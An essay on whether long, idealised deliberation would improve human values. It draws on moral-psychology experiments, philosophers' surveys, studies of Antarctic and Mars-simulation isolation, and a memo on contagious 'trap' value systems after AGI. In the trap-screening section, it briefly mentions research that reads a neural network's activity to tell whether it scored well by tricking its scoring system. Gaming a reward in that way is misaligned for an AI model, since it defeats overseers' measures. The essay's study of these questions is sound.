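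Schwitzgebel and Cushman asked half of the participants to reflect for at least 15 seconds before answering, and to consider arguments on both sides and other ways of describing the case. This group took about twice as long as the others, with a median of 98 seconds on the first boxcar case compared with 49. Reflection did not reduce the effect of the order in which people read the cases, or the effect of wording. It did change their answers, with 39 per cent of the reflective group rating their two boxcar cases the same, compared with 54 per cent of the others.

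Expertise did not help either. Among professors who specialised in ethics, 26 per cent rated the two cases the same if they read Switch first, and 56 per cent if they read it second. Philosophers who said they already had stable opinions on these problems were swayed as much as everyone else. Philosophers as a whole showed a slight trend towards smaller order effects in whether they rated the two cases the same, but it could easily be chance, and wording effects showed no such trend.

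If people build general principles on judgements like these, the order in which they happened to read the cases could affect much of what they think later, but the evidence is mixed. In Schwitzgebel and Cushman's first study, the order influenced which principles philosophers went on to accept, but the second study did not confirm this. In the second study, though, 32 per cent of philosophers who had read Drop thought it better to harm someone face to face than impersonally, compared with 22 per cent of those who had read Push. The other academics showed no clear difference. Perhaps philosophers are quicker than other academics to adjust their principles to fit what they have just said about a case.

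Horvath and Wiegmann's *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments* is slightly more favourable to philosophers. They tested moral philosophers and laypeople on five kinds of framing. In one case, a man can make a noise that will draw a shark away from five swimmers and towards a fisherman. Laypeople were more willing to approve when the question mentioned saving the swimmers than when it mentioned killing the fisherman, while philosophers showed no significant difference. But one of the researchers conceded that the laypeople's result would not be significant after correcting for the number of tests. Across all five cases, framing affected philosophers somewhat less than laypeople, but the difference could be due to chance and was far smaller than the gap between a chess master and a beginner.

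Philosophical training may still be useful despite these results. Other researchers have found that philosophers are unusually good at trick maths problems and at evaluating arguments. People choose whether to become philosophers, so the comparison can't separate the effects of training from differences in who chooses it. A rating given after 98 seconds is also less considered than a position a philosopher would defend in a book. Schwitzgebel and Cushman still suspect that order and wording would stop making much difference at a high enough level of expertise.

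Professional philosophers still disagree about morality after careers of careful thought. The PhilPapers surveys asked for their views in 2009 and 2020. Of the 1,785 who completed the second survey, 37 per cent leaned towards virtue ethics (which centres on character), 32 per cent towards deontology (duty) and 31 per cent towards consequentialism (outcomes). Some chose more than one. Respondents also disagreed about what makes a life go well, which any plan for the far future would have to settle. About half thought that certain things are good for people whether or not they want or enjoy them, 19 per cent thought that a good life consists of getting what one wants, and 13 per cent thought that only experiences such as pleasure matter.

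Philosophers remained about as divided after another eleven years of work. Among people who answered both surveys, support for most positions moved by less than two percentage points. Respondents in 2020 agreed more on some practical questions, with 82 per cent calling early abortion permissible and 75 per cent opposing capital punishment. This fits MacAskill and Moorhouse's suggestion that people can agree about what to do now but would want very different things if they had unlimited resources. The survey may overstate how much careful thinkers have to disagree, because fewer than a quarter of the philosophers invited in 2020 finished it and academics build their reputations partly by disagreeing.

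### What the researchers could measure

The usual proxies for moral improvement in these studies are consistency, resistance to framing, factual knowledge, stability and agreement, but agents can show all of them while wanting something worthless. Clippy, Carlsmith's paperclip-maximising robot, would do very well on these measures. Its judgements would be consistent, and they would not depend on whether a question mentioned deaths or lives saved. It could learn any number of facts and would still give the same answers a year later. Copies of Clippy would also agree with one another about everything.

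Low scores are more informative. If someone chooses the gamble when a question mentions deaths but refuses it when the same question mentions survivors, at least one answer depends on something other than how many people live. This measure is probably the best of the stand-ins, as long as the difference in wording is irrelevant. The psychologist David Mandel has argued that people may take "200 people will be saved" to mean at least 200, which would make refusing the gamble sensible. Schwitzgebel and Cushman reply that the wording should then have had the same effect when people saw it second, and that experts know the numbers are meant to be exact.

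The effect of the order in which people read cases is harder to judge than the effect of wording. Someone who has just thought about pushing a hiker to his death may notice something troubling about the switch that they would otherwise have missed. If so, they learned something from the first case, and the fault is that people who read about the switch first never went back to revise their answer to it.

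Someone whose moral judgements are inconsistent has something to fix, but they can't work out which judgement to give up from the inconsistency alone. They can treat Push and Switch alike by approving of both or condemning both. Armstrong's imaginary selves became more consistent as they went from caring about humans to caring about rocks.

Knowledge is useful to measure because researchers can mark the answers. Learning more helps people who are wrong about how to get what they want, like Fred with his boxes. But people can learn more without any lasting change in what they want. Ten months later, the voters from Dallas knew more about who controlled Congress, but most of their new opinions on policy had faded.

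Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong note in a study of how stable moral judgements are that many psychologists think people's values anchor their judgements across different situations. An opinion that changes from week to week may therefore not express a value. But stability does not show that an opinion is right, because a stable opinion may be a prejudice, or a mistake that people can no longer reason their way out of.

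Agreement is good evidence when people reach it independently, but weaker evidence when they have spent a weekend discussing the question together. Agreement among experts also depends a lot on the question. The topic of the meat study was chosen partly because philosophers widely agree that the average North American should eat less factory-farmed meat. Yet in the 2020 survey, 48 per cent of philosophers thought it permissible to eat meat in ordinary circumstances, and 45 per cent did not. Someone can consistently accept meat from a good farm and reject factory farming, but a researcher who marked students against expert opinion would get different results from the two questions.

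### From a career to a civilisation

None of these experiments had people deliberate for longer than a weekend. Ten thousand years is more than a million times longer, and about 250 times as long as a forty-year career. The results of the short studies can't simply be extrapolated, because longer deliberation could bring benefits or harms that they missed. Two extra minutes did nothing for the Czech students, but Fred's hatred took years to fade. Similarly, a change that looks harmless after one weekend of deliberation might be harmful after a thousand.

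The only evidence on the longer periods is historical. Fishkin and Siu mention in their article on Dallas that American opinion on civil rights changed dramatically over several decades, and that opinion on same-sex marriage changed faster. So large changes can build up over time, even though those from one weekend mostly disappeared within a year. But it is hard to tell how much of the historical change came from reflection. Laws, protests and new ways of earning a living also changed people's minds, and some people who died were replaced by others who had grown up with different views.

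The philosophers' surveys show how much a change in a group's membership can affect its overall opinion. Between 2009 and 2020, opinion in philosophy departments shifted towards the view that people can know some things without relying on experience, but among philosophers who answered both surveys, it shifted the other way. Much of the difference came from younger philosophers who had not taken the first survey. A civilisation could likewise finish a long reflection with new values even if hardly anyone in it had changed their mind.

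MacAskill and Moorhouse raise a larger problem, which is that people judge this record by values they got from it. Suppose values move one unit in a random direction every generation. After n generations they will typically be about √n units from where they began. Values from 100 generations ago, or roughly 3,000 years, would then be about 10 units from present ones, those from 25 generations ago about 5, and those from four generations ago about 2. Anyone who scored past societies by how close they came to present values would see a long climb towards the present, even though the changes had no overall direction. People 100 generations from now would likewise see a climb towards their own values.

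Ord needs more than a trend towards present values to show that the process works. This doesn't imply that the abolition of slavery was random drift, which almost nobody believes. Evidence that several societies reached the same conclusion without copying one another would help, which is why it matters whether liberal values spread in a single wave. So would evidence that people who held the old view changed their minds after learning facts that they themselves thought relevant.

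### An experiment that would separate the views

Researchers could at least test the effects of deliberating for months. They would randomly assign volunteers to deliberate for a day, to deliberate for three months in the same group, or to join a relay. In the relay, each group would work for a day and leave two pages of notes for a new group from the same pool, and the relay would run for as many days as the three-month groups met. The new groups would substitute for fresh copies of the same people, since humans can't be reset. All groups would consider the same questions, such as what people owe to animals or to those not yet born. They would also have the same readings, but half of the groups in each arm would read them in reverse order.

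One of the readings would be a persuasive essay whose conclusion depended on a factual or statistical error that the organisers could prove. This would give the study one question with a known answer. Another reading would make a sound argument that was hard to summarise, to test how much the relay lost. Before they began, participants would write down which changes in their values they would welcome and which they would regard as corruption. At the end, strangers from the same pool would read each group's reasons, without knowing how long it had met, and say whether its members' values had improved. The three views lead to different predictions:

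| Measure | If people should take as long as they need | If reflection leads people astray | If stages and resets help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gap between groups with opposite reading orders | Shrinks over three months | Stays the same or grows | Smaller in the relay than in the three-month groups |
| Groups that find the planted error | More after three months than after a day | No more after three months, and perhaps fewer | Most in the relay |
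| Strangers' verdict on the changes | Mostly favourable once they have read the reasons | Mostly unfavourable, while participants grow more confident | More favourable to the relay than to the three-month groups |

The relay should also keep most of the hard argument. If it caught every error but lost nearly everything that did not fit on two pages, its results would be safe but not very useful.

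The study would have to be large. Suppose that after one day reading order had as big an effect as it did for Push and Switch, and that three months of deliberation halved that effect. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference, the organisers would need about 2,500 people in those two arms alone, and more in practice because members of a group influence one another. That is nearly five times as many as went to Dallas, and half of them would have to stay for three months. The organisers could start more cheaply by running an ordinary deliberative poll with two reading orders and inviting a random half of the participants back every month for a year.

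Strangers can reject a real improvement, as Yudkowsky's Americans of 1800 would have, so the organisers could have them judge twice, once after reading only the conclusions and again after reading the reasons. If reading the reasons persuaded them to accept both a sound conclusion and the conclusion of the essay with the planted error, their approval would be poor evidence that anyone's values had improved.

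## What prolonged deliberation does to a person

The studies of moral judgement lasted a weekend at most, which is too short to show whether long deliberation wears people down. The nearest evidence comes from people who spent months cut off from ordinary life for other reasons. Most of them had jobs to do and were not trying to work out their values, so their records are better evidence of the strain of the setting than of deliberation. A designer could also give a deliberator a far better life than these people had. Wei Dai imagines an idealised human as a simulated person in a familiar, safe and supportive virtual world, with other people around and no powerful outsiders trying to manipulate them.

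| Setting | Usual length | Company | Variety | Free to leave |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antarctic winter | 6 to 14 months | About ten to 200 people | Little | Not until summer |
| Mars simulation | 8 to 17 months | Three to five others | Little | Yes |
| Solitary confinement | Days to decades | Almost none | Almost none | No |
| Silent meditation retreat | Days to months | Others, but little talk | Little | Usually |
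| Deliberator in a good simulation | Years to millennia | As much as they want | As much as they want | Depends on the design |

### Winters in Antarctica

*On the Ice*, by the anthropologist Palinkas, summarises four decades of research on Americans who spent the winter at Antarctic stations. At McMurdo, the largest station, 62 per cent of the crew members interviewed about the winter of 1989 said they had felt depressed, and 52 per cent had trouble concentrating or remembering things. Most of these symptoms were mild. About 5 per cent of winterers develop a psychiatric disorder that needs treatment. That rate is no higher than in the general population, but the American programme had already turned away anyone with a psychiatric history or current symptoms.

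Japanese crews had similar trouble. Fukunishi, Ono and colleagues (2024), in *Investigation of risk factors associated with the development of depressive symptoms*, followed 68 people who had no more than trivial symptoms before they left. Twenty-five reached at least the threshold for mild depression during the year, and eight of those scored in the range the researchers counted as major depression. People who set out with a few slight symptoms, or who were prone to worry and irritability, were more likely to be among the 25.

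The brain changes too. The Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *How Extreme Environmental Conditions Affect the Human Brain* (2019) describes nine people who spent 14 months at the German station Neumayer III. Afterwards, part of the hippocampus, which people use for memory and finding their way, was smaller than in a comparison group. The study's leader put the average loss at about 7 per cent, according to Penn Today's *Antarctic study shows isolation monotony may change human brain* (2019). Levels of a protein that helps nerve cells grow had dropped within three months and were still low six weeks after the expedition. People who lost more volume also improved less with practice on cognitive tests.

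Nine people is a small sample, but a study of 25 people who stayed at the French-Italian station Concordia for an average of 12.7 months found something similar. *Measuring the impact of loneliness and social isolation on our brains* (Horvath, 2025) reports that the volume of some brain areas was lower straight after the winter, and that most of the loss had reversed six months after the crew got home. Crew members who slept better lost less volume.

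Palinkas reports that winterers find the isolation and confinement harder to live with than the climate, so a simulation that left out the cold and the dark would not remove the main difficulty. Winterers miss the people they would normally turn to, and they can't get away from the people they are with. *The role of circadian phase in sleep and performance during Antarctic winter* reports that 30 per cent of expeditioners noticed at least a moderate degree of personal conflict in the first month of winter, and 73 per cent did in the sixth. Their scores on a standard scale of anxiety and stress did not change over the same months, but their scores for tension and anger rose on another questionnaire. Someone checking on a group of deliberators could easily miss this kind of strain by choosing the wrong questionnaire.

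But many people enjoy wintering in Antarctica. In a survey of Australian expedition members, good experiences were far more common than bad ones, according to USC Dworak-Peck, a school of social work, and many people volunteer to go back. Later health records are also fairly reassuring. *On the Ice* links wintering with fewer hospital admissions afterwards, and Palinkas's *A Longitudinal Study of Disease Incidence Among Antarctic Winter-Over Personnel* found no significant difference between Navy winterers and a comparison group over the following 12 months.

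### Simulated flights to Mars

In 2010 and 2011, six men lived for 520 days in sealed chambers in Moscow to simulate a flight to Mars and back. They could leave at any time, but none did. Basner, Dinges and colleagues (2014), in *Psychological and Behavioral Changes during Confinement in a 520-Day Simulated Interplanetary Mission*, tested them every week and tracked their sleep. Two of the six showed no sign of distress or disturbed behaviour. One man reported symptoms of depression in 93 per cent of weeks, though the symptoms were usually too slight to count as even mild depression. Another had worsening insomnia and accounted for 64 per cent of the whole crew's lapses of attention. The other two stopped sleeping at the same times as the rest of the crew, because one took long naps and the other lived on a 25-hour day. For a fifth of the mission, one of them was asleep while the rest of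 the crew was awake, or the reverse.

These figures may understate the crew's distress. Before the mission, the man with the depressive symptoms had scored lowest on a test of how favourably people present themselves, so his crewmates may have been less willing to report symptoms. Three of them reported no symptoms of depression in 74 weeks, which would be remarkable if they answered honestly.

The effects of confinement seem to depend on how long it lasts. An earlier 105-day trial in the same facility had no measurable effect on stress hormones or sleep, according to a comparison in *Multi-System Adaptation to Confinement During the 180-Day Controlled Ecological Life Support System*. Over 520 days, levels of the stress hormone cortisol rose, according to the review *Sensory Deprivation and the Brain* (Marazziti, Russomanno and colleagues, 2026). A designer who tested a reflection process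 for three months and found nothing wrong would still know little about its effects in the second year.

Some crew members have left isolation simulations early. One of the six people on the 254-day SIRIUS-21 mission left because of an injury. In an older Moscow simulation, whose crews had not trained together, someone walked out on day 63, probably over a conflict at a New Year's party. But four volunteers completed a longer simulation on 31 October 2026, after 378 days in NASA's simulated Mars habitat in Houston. They had no windows and could contact their families only by delayed email. In NASA's *CHAPEA Mission 2 Crew Reflects After 378 Days on Simulated Mars* (2026), the medical officer, Ellen Ellis, says that "most days, I don't feel isolated", because she had three teammates to rely on. Interaksyon's *Crew from NASA's simulated Mars mission emerges after 378 days in isolation* (2026)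 reports that on her way out she also described the year as "living in captivity of our own free will". NASA's scientists were still preparing to process the health data when the mission ended, so for now the crew's own accounts are the main evidence.

Crews as a whole generally stay mentally sharp. *Cognitive performance in ISS astronauts on 6-month low earth orbit missions* mentions several long simulations and Antarctic stays in which average mental performance did not decline. A minority did decline, including people with depressive symptoms, people who were stressed and short of sleep, and people who lost more volume in the hippocampus.

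The long-term risk depends greatly on whether the same people are always the vulnerable ones. Five per cent of Antarctic winterers develop a disorder. If everyone faced a fresh 5 per cent risk each year, only 8 per cent would get through fifty years without one (0.95^50). If the same vulnerable people accounted for all the cases, 95 per cent would. Records that cover one year per person fit both forecasts. The Moscow results lean towards the second, since the men's problems mostly began early and persisted, and stable differences between the men explained more than half of the variation in how they said they felt. If the second forecast is right, a designer could find suitable deliberators with a fairly short trial, but filling a simulation with copies of one untested person would be very risky, because the copies would tend to share any weakness that person had.

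### Solitude, silence and rumination

Yudkowsky did not want to extrapolate who someone would become in a padded cell, and solitary confinement is the nearest real equivalent. The psychiatrist Stuart Grassian described its effects in 1983 after interviewing 14 isolated prisoners in Massachusetts, who reported hallucinations, panic and confused thinking that usually faded soon after the isolation ended. The prisoners were suing over their conditions, so they had a reason to stress the harm. Maureen O'Keefe and colleagues later followed isolated prisoners and comparison groups in Colorado for a year. Across the whole sample, 7 per cent got worse on a symptom questionnaire, 20 per cent improved and the rest stayed much the same. Critics objected that prisoners may not answer such questionnaires candidly.

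Nobody proposes to treat a deliberator like this. The prison studies are mainly relevant to designs in which one person starts out alone and has to create their own companions, as in Christiano's early proposal. Marazziti and colleagues conclude that the harm from sensory deprivation depends on how long it lasts, whether the person chose it and how vulnerable they already were. People who float in a dark, silent tank for an hour or so often come out calmer. But after only ten hours alone, volunteers' brains responded to pictures of people socializing much as they responded to pictures of food after ten hours without eating.

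Meditation retreats are a closer match in one respect, because people go on them to examine their own minds. The psychologist Deane Shapiro studied 27 experienced meditators around the time of a retreat and reported in 1992 that 17 of them had suffered at least one adverse effect from meditating. Two had been seriously harmed. The group as a whole still reported more good effects than bad. Jared Lindahl and colleagues (2017) interviewed meditators who had run into difficulties and found that some had been struggling for years, so the harm can outlast the retreat. Because they looked for people with problems, their interviews can't show how common such problems are.

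The closest research on the effects of the thinking itself is on rumination, which psychologists define as dwelling repeatedly on one's own distress, its causes and its meaning. Susan Nolen-Hoeksema and Jannay Morrow happened to have questioned 137 students two weeks before the 1989 earthquake near San Francisco. Students who already tended to ruminate were more depressed than the others both ten days and seven weeks after the earthquake. In a later experiment, people who were already depressed felt worse after eight minutes of guided rumination and better after eight minutes of distraction. So rumination can do harm within minutes, and at least some of that harm reverses quickly too.

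A deliberator who spends all day asking what they really care about might be doing something similar to rumination. However, moral philosophy is mostly about other people and often reaches a conclusion, while rumination is repetitive and about oneself. The most likely danger is that a deliberator who gets stuck will start to ruminate. Someone who has failed for six months to decide whether a life of mere contentment is worth living may start to wonder what is wrong with them.

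### Past the age of 122

The oldest person on record, Jeanne Calment, died in 1997 at 122. A mind that ran for a thousand years would live more than eight times as long, and the little we know about very long lives comes from people with ageing bodies. Designers could leave ageing out of a simulation, which would remove a known cause of decline but also make the records of old people a poor guide to how the simulated mind would change.

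Memory would be an early difficulty. An ordinary brain has limited room, and people forget most of what happened to them within a few decades. By year 800, a deliberator might still hold a conclusion from year 200 without remembering why. Notes would help, but someone who wrote one page a day for a thousand years would need about two years of 16-hour days to reread them all at two minutes a page. Designers could enlarge the memory instead, but they would then be running a kind of mind that has never existed, and would have to decide which changes still left it the same person.

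Habits of thought could also harden, which might protect good values against drift but would protect mistakes equally well. As a group, professional philosophers barely changed their views in the eleven years between two surveys. In a society of mortals, people with fixed ideas die and others grow up without them, but someone who had defended a theory for 300 years could go on defending it for another 700.

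A deliberator could lose touch with anyone able to notice a change. In ordinary life, friends, employers and physical facts help reveal such changes. The Moscow crew reported 41 conflicts with mission control and only eight with one another, so even willing volunteers may come to resent the people who check on them. Checks can also be too infrequent. *Psychological monitoring in isolated, confined, and extreme environments* warns that monthly assessments in Antarctica can miss acute episodes that start and end between them. In a simulation running a million times faster than real time, a thousand years would pass in under nine hours, so the staff outside could miss an entire breakdown during a short break.

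The deliberator might stop caring about the question. Some people who spend the winter in Antarctica enter a state researchers call "psychological hibernation". The review *Human social isolation and stress* describes it as emotional flatness, or a reduced appetite for stimulation, and suggests that it may help people cope. It probably does help someone who only has to last until spring, but a deliberator in that state might accept any answer that would end the work, or never answer at all.

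All the crews also knew roughly when they would go home. Some studies have found a slump after the halfway point, when people realise they still have just as long to go. Basner and colleagues looked for such a slump in the third quarter of the Moscow mission and found none. Someone deliberating with no end date would have neither a halfway point to dread nor a homecoming to look forward to, and none of these studies can show which absence would matter more.

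Resets would avoid many of these problems by keeping each run short, but the person would miss everything people learn only by living longer.

### Knowing that one is in a simulation

Some problems would arise even if the deliberator stayed healthy. Vladimir Slepnev, a contributor to LessWrong, pointed out that an idealised person might conclude that they were probably in a simulation and behave differently as a result. For example, they might give the answer they thought would please whoever they guessed was running it. They might also worry about what would happen to them once they had answered.

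Designers could tell the deliberator the truth from the start, as Leake does with Cindy. This removes the shock but not the temptation to act on the knowledge. Hiding the truth seems worse, because the deliberator would lack a fact that matters to their decisions. It is also unlikely to work for long on somebody with centuries to think and unlimited computing power.

Dai handles such uncertainty by regarding himself as all of his possible copies at once, simulated or not, and choosing for all of them. A deliberator who reasoned this way would not have to work out which copy they were, but they would still have to decide how much each copy's influence mattered, and that judgment can change. Dai has said that over about 15 years he came to give his influence through simulated copies roughly as much weight as his influence on unsimulated worlds. He may well be right, but an AI that acted on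 his wishes would have received different instructions at the beginning and end of that period.

Dai raised the problem that simulated people might selfishly direct the AI to benefit themselves. If Fred's considered values were partly selfish, a simulated copy of him who did this would not be making a mistake. He would hold exactly the values the designers meant to extrapolate, but "me" would refer to the copy rather than to Fred.

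Longer reflection probably makes this worse. A copy who is one day old has the real Fred's plans, loves the same people, and may feel that Fred's future is his own. After a thousand years, the copy has lived a separate life, perhaps with a family inside the simulation, and Fred is someone he parted from long ago. He may also demand more, if MacAskill and Moorhouse are right that long reflection pushes people towards desires that more resources can always help satisfy.

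He might also reason his way out of it. The essay *Where do selfish values come from?* suggests that a person could come to see the way experience had shaped their values as a mistake, and try to undo it. If they went back to the values they had before their first observation, they would no longer be selfish, presumably because at that point they did not yet know which person they were. The essay also considers freezing selfish values as they are. A copy who did that would stay loyal to himself permanently, and the designers can't count on him to undo his selfish values instead.

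### Choosing one's own experiences

In a discussion with Christiano and Dai, another participant worried that idealised people would be out of touch. He said he would often trust people in a situation over idealised people reasoning about it from somewhere safe. His example was the journalist Christopher Hitchens, who thought waterboarding was an acceptable way to interrogate prisoners until he tried it himself. Christiano replied that idealised people can choose to have any experience they think would improve their views, while real people have to make do with whatever experiences technology and competition allow. Dai added that idealised people could wait until they had found a safe way to try something new.

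The other participant mostly accepted this, though he suspected an idealised person would choose not to be waterboarded, however much they might learn from it. Christiano did not claim that free choice solved everything. He mentioned Slepnev's point and Dai's point about selfishness as ways idealisation might unavoidably "break" a person. The copy of Fred, for instance, would still be a copy whatever experiences it chose.

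His answer deals with many of the hardships in the human evidence. A deliberator who felt lonely could find company, and one who was bored could travel or take ten years off. But somebody has to notice the need and want to meet it. A person in psychological hibernation has less appetite for new experiences just when they would help most. Rumination may be worse, because it can feel productive. Sonja Lyubomirsky and Nolen-Hoeksema found in 1993 that people in a low mood who had just been ruminating felt they were gaining insight, and were less willing to do pleasant things they expected to enjoy. If such people were free to choose whatever would most improve their views, they might well keep ruminating.

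So the reply works best for troubles that feel bad and leave a person's judgement intact. The insomniac in Moscow knew he was sleeping badly, and with better doctors and no schedule he might have fixed it. The reply works much less well when the damage impairs the judgement needed to detect it, or when the damage feels like wisdom or peace. A deliberator could agree in advance, while still well, to take regular breaks and let someone else end a session. But they would also have to give up the right to cancel the agreement later, so a deliberator who was still healthy and had a good reason to continue would have to stop too.

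## How harmful ideas can spread through a reflecting group

Someone who goes wrong while deliberating in a group may convince the people who would otherwise have corrected them, whereas someone deliberating alone misleads only themselves. Memetic capture happens when an idea takes over a person or a group because it spreads well or is hard to give up, whether or not it is good. Keeping deliberators apart would prevent most of this, but it would lose much of what makes reflection useful. Yudkowsky thought that being with others makes people kinder, and in Fishkin's polls people hardly changed their minds until they talked to one another.

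### What counts as a trap

A researcher at the Alignment Research Center, which works on AI safety, wrote *Balancing exploration and resistance to memetic threats after AGI* as a conference memo in January 2024 and published it later. It considers a future in which people can settle the stars and have a superintelligent AI that does what they want. The author agrees that people should keep reflecting on their values then, but sees a substantial chance that they would do it badly enough to cause a catastrophe.

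The memo compares a value system with the one a person would reach through a "perfect" reflective process, in which an outside observer looking back would find that nothing had gone wrong. A value system is good for that person if it is at least half as good as the one they would reach this way, and bad if it is at most 1 per cent as good. It is viral if merely considering it gives them a more than 50 per cent chance of adopting it permanently. A trap is a value system that is both viral and bad.

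These thresholds exclude many harmful ideas. A value system that is 30 per cent as good as the ideal is not a trap, even if it permanently converts nine in ten of the people who consider it. Such a system could still keep a civilisation from achieving most of what it might have. A worthless value system that converts only 40 per cent of people is not a trap either. The author says that ideas a little less contagious than traps could also destroy much of the future's value.

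The author gives several reasons to expect traps. A value system can include an instruction never to consider any other, and somebody who fully obeyed it would never leave. People today often disobey such instructions, but mind-control technology could change that. The author also takes the billions of followers of Christianity and Islam as evidence that some value systems are very contagious. Nobody has yet searched hard for the most contagious ideas, but someone with a superintelligent AI could test ideas on simulated people and keep the ones that won the most converts. People's defences would improve too, and the author doesn't know whether they would improve more than the methods for spreading ideas.

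None of this shows that contagious value systems are bad. The author expects them to be somewhat better than average, because it is usually easier to convince people of true things. But the author thinks this link is weak and might reverse among the most contagious ideas, and puts the burden of proof on anyone who thinks nearly all of them are good. That is reasonable, but a value system can be far from good without being as terrible as the definition of a trap requires.

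### The duty to listen

If people ignore new value systems, they will probably settle on their final values too early. The author therefore thinks that thorough exploration needs something like a duty to listen, under which people must consider any new value system that might be substantially better than their own. But harmful ideas spread to people who consider them. People can't just refuse to hear anything unusually persuasive, because the best ideas will probably be persuasive too. They need a way to tell good contagious ideas from bad ones without considering either.

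An example with invented numbers shows how the two aims conflict. Suppose 1 per cent of new value systems are traps, each of which catches half the people who consider it, and 2 per cent are good. Each new value system a person considers then has a 0.5 per cent chance of catching them, so after n value systems the share of people caught is 1 − 0.995^n. Among those not caught, the share who have met at least one good value system is about 1 − 0.98^n.

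| Ideas considered | Deliberators caught by a trap | Free deliberators who have met a good value system |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5% | 18% |
| 50 | 22% | 64% |
| 139 | 50% | 94% |
| 500 | 92% | Practically all |

After 139 ideas, half of the deliberators have been caught by a harmful one, and nearly all the others have met a good value system. At each step, a person is four times as likely to meet a good value system as to get caught, so if people could recognise the first good one and stop there, 80 per cent would be safe. But they may not recognise it, and the duty to listen requires them to continue in case the next one is better.

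The memo also states the two aims formally: within a billion years, most people should have considered a value system that is good for them, and fewer than half of those people should have considered a trap. With the invented numbers, and assuming that people stop exploring once a trap catches them, both aims hold if everyone stops after roughly 40 to 80 ideas. Nobody knows the real rates, so nobody could calculate when to stop this way. The aims are also quite undemanding. A civilisation could meet both even if only about a quarter of its people had considered a good value system and avoided every trap, and some of that quarter might have rejected the good system.

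In a group, people caught in a trap also recruit others. Suppose each convert explains the trap to three people on average and convinces half of those who have not yet joined. Each early convert then produces 1.5 more, and in the standard epidemic model about 58 per cent of the population eventually joins. A duty to listen makes this worse, because nobody may refuse the conversation.

People might also stop listening to one another. A commenter on an essay by Christiano worried about persuasion so powerful that Alice could no longer tell whether Bob was arguing in good faith or manipulating her. Small groups of people who trusted one another could still deliberate, but outsiders would be afraid to listen to what they had learned.

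### Four ways to keep traps out

Two of the memo's four suggested remedies came at least partly from MacAskill. The author offers all four as possibilities and has not worked any out in detail.

One safeguard is to screen ideas by looking at how a brain responds to them. Some researchers study whether a neural network's internal activity can show if it scored well on a task by doing it properly or by tricking the scoring system. Similarly, with good enough tools for reading brains, an AI could simulate a person hearing an argument and check whether it convinced them through sound reasoning or by exploiting a weakness. Real people would hear only the arguments that passed.

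Even an imperfect screen would help a lot. If it stopped 95 per cent of the traps in the illustration, half the people would be caught after about 2,800 proposed ideas instead of 139. But someone who wanted to spread a trap could keep altering it until it passed, so the 5 per cent that got through would include the most carefully designed traps. The screen also needs examples of people changing their minds for good reasons, and somebody has to choose them. Carlsmith's novel, which turns altruists into egoists without a single false statement, shows how hard that choice can be. A new moral insight might also look abnormal only because no brain had responded that way before.

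The author next suggests designing the reflection so that all ideas are less contagious, perhaps by making people wait a year before they argue for a view they have just adopted. In the epidemic example, halving the rate of conversion would mean that each convert made only 0.75 more on average, and an outbreak would typically end after reaching about four people. Unfortunately, the same would happen to an equally persuasive good idea.

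The method works better if good ideas are more persuasive than traps. Suppose a good idea convinces 60 per cent of people and a trap convinces 50 per cent, with three conversations per convert as before. If the designers cut both rates by 40 per cent, each convert to the trap produces an average of 0.9 new converts, so the trap dies out. Each convert to the good idea produces 1.08, so it keeps spreading, but it reaches only about one person in seven. With a cut of 30 per cent the trap would spread as well, and with a cut of 50 per cent neither would, so the designers would have little room for error.

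MacAskill's idea of moral trade could work even if most designs for reflection fail. Humanity could try 100 kinds of reflection in different parts of the universe. If ten led to good values and 90 ended in traps, the groups might want such different things that trade could still leave the good values 90 per cent satisfied across the whole universe. If each design had an independent 10 per cent chance of success, at least one would almost certainly succeed, but the designs could all share a flaw that nobody noticed.

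Trade also requires the trapped groups to have goals that leave room for everyone else's. A group that only wanted to spend its own days praising its founder might give up most of its galaxies for little in return, but one that wanted every mind in the universe to praise its founder would have little reason to trade. Contagious value systems seem especially likely to include a wish to convert others. The negotiators would also have to understand what the other side wanted, and might fall into the same trap while learning about it.

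The last remedy is a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method for convincing someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. For instance, Alice can prove to Bob that she has solved a sudoku without showing him any of the numbers she filled in. In the memo's example, Alice and Bob agree that a good value system should have some property P. Alice says she has found one with this property, but Bob suspects a trap. She could prove her claim without telling him what the value system is.

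This only works for properties that people can state precisely enough to check by computation. Alice might be able to prove that her value system doesn't recommend torture in any of a million listed cases, but nobody knows how to express "good" in that form. If P covers only part of what matters, a trap can have property P too. Bob would also have to hear the full argument over which P to use, and that argument could itself spread bad ideas. Even with a perfect proof, he would be in the position of ordinary Joe, who has to decide whether to hand over the future to values he does not understand.

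### What happens when like-minded people talk

Nobody has observed a trap as the memo defines it, but researchers have studied milder ways groups go wrong. The best known is group polarisation, in which people who already lean one way lean further that way after talking to one another. *What Happened on Deliberation Day?* (Schkade, Sunstein and Hastie, 2007) describes an experiment with 63 citizens of Colorado. People from Boulder, which is mostly liberal, and people from Colorado Springs, which is mostly conservative, met separately to discuss global warming, affirmative action and civil unions for same-sex couples. The liberals became more liberal on all three issues and the conservatives more conservative.

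*When Deliberation Produces Extremism* (Schkade, Sunstein and Hastie, 2010) also reports that opinions within each camp became more extreme and more alike even when people stated them anonymously, which suggests that they were not simply going along with the group in public. The sample of 63 people was small, though, and the experiment does not show whether the new opinions would have lasted.

More extreme opinions can be a reasonable response to new evidence. Six people might each think a claim is twice as likely to be true as false because each has found a different piece of evidence for it. If they pool their evidence, they should put the odds at 64 to 1 (2^6), assuming that each started from even odds and the pieces are independent. If all six had read the same newspaper article, they should stay at 2 to 1, however many of them mention it.

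In *Extremism and Social Learning*, Glaeser and Sunstein think people often fail to make this correction. They call such people "Credulous Bayesians", who update their beliefs on what others say but give it too much weight. In the example, a credulous member of the second group would also end up at 64 to 1 after hearing everyone in the room repeat the same article.

This is a serious problem for designs that rely on copies of one person, because the copies share the same blind spots. If Leake's 1,000 Cindys agree, their agreement is little more evidence than one Cindy's opinion. The copies know this and could allow for it, but they would have to remember to do so every time, even though agreement among many people has felt like good evidence all their lives.

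The results are much better when the people and the arguments are more varied. In *Deliberative Distortions?*, Luskin, Sood and colleagues studied 21 moderated deliberative polls of the kind Fishkin runs, covering 2,601 cases of a small group discussing an issue. They put opinions on a scale from 0 to 1, with 0.5 as neutral, and counted a group as polarising if its average moved towards the nearer end. They also checked whether members became more alike, and whether groups moved towards the opinions of men, better-educated people and richer people. None of these effects was routine or strong. The groups became very slightly more alike, and on average they moved slightly away from the extremes.

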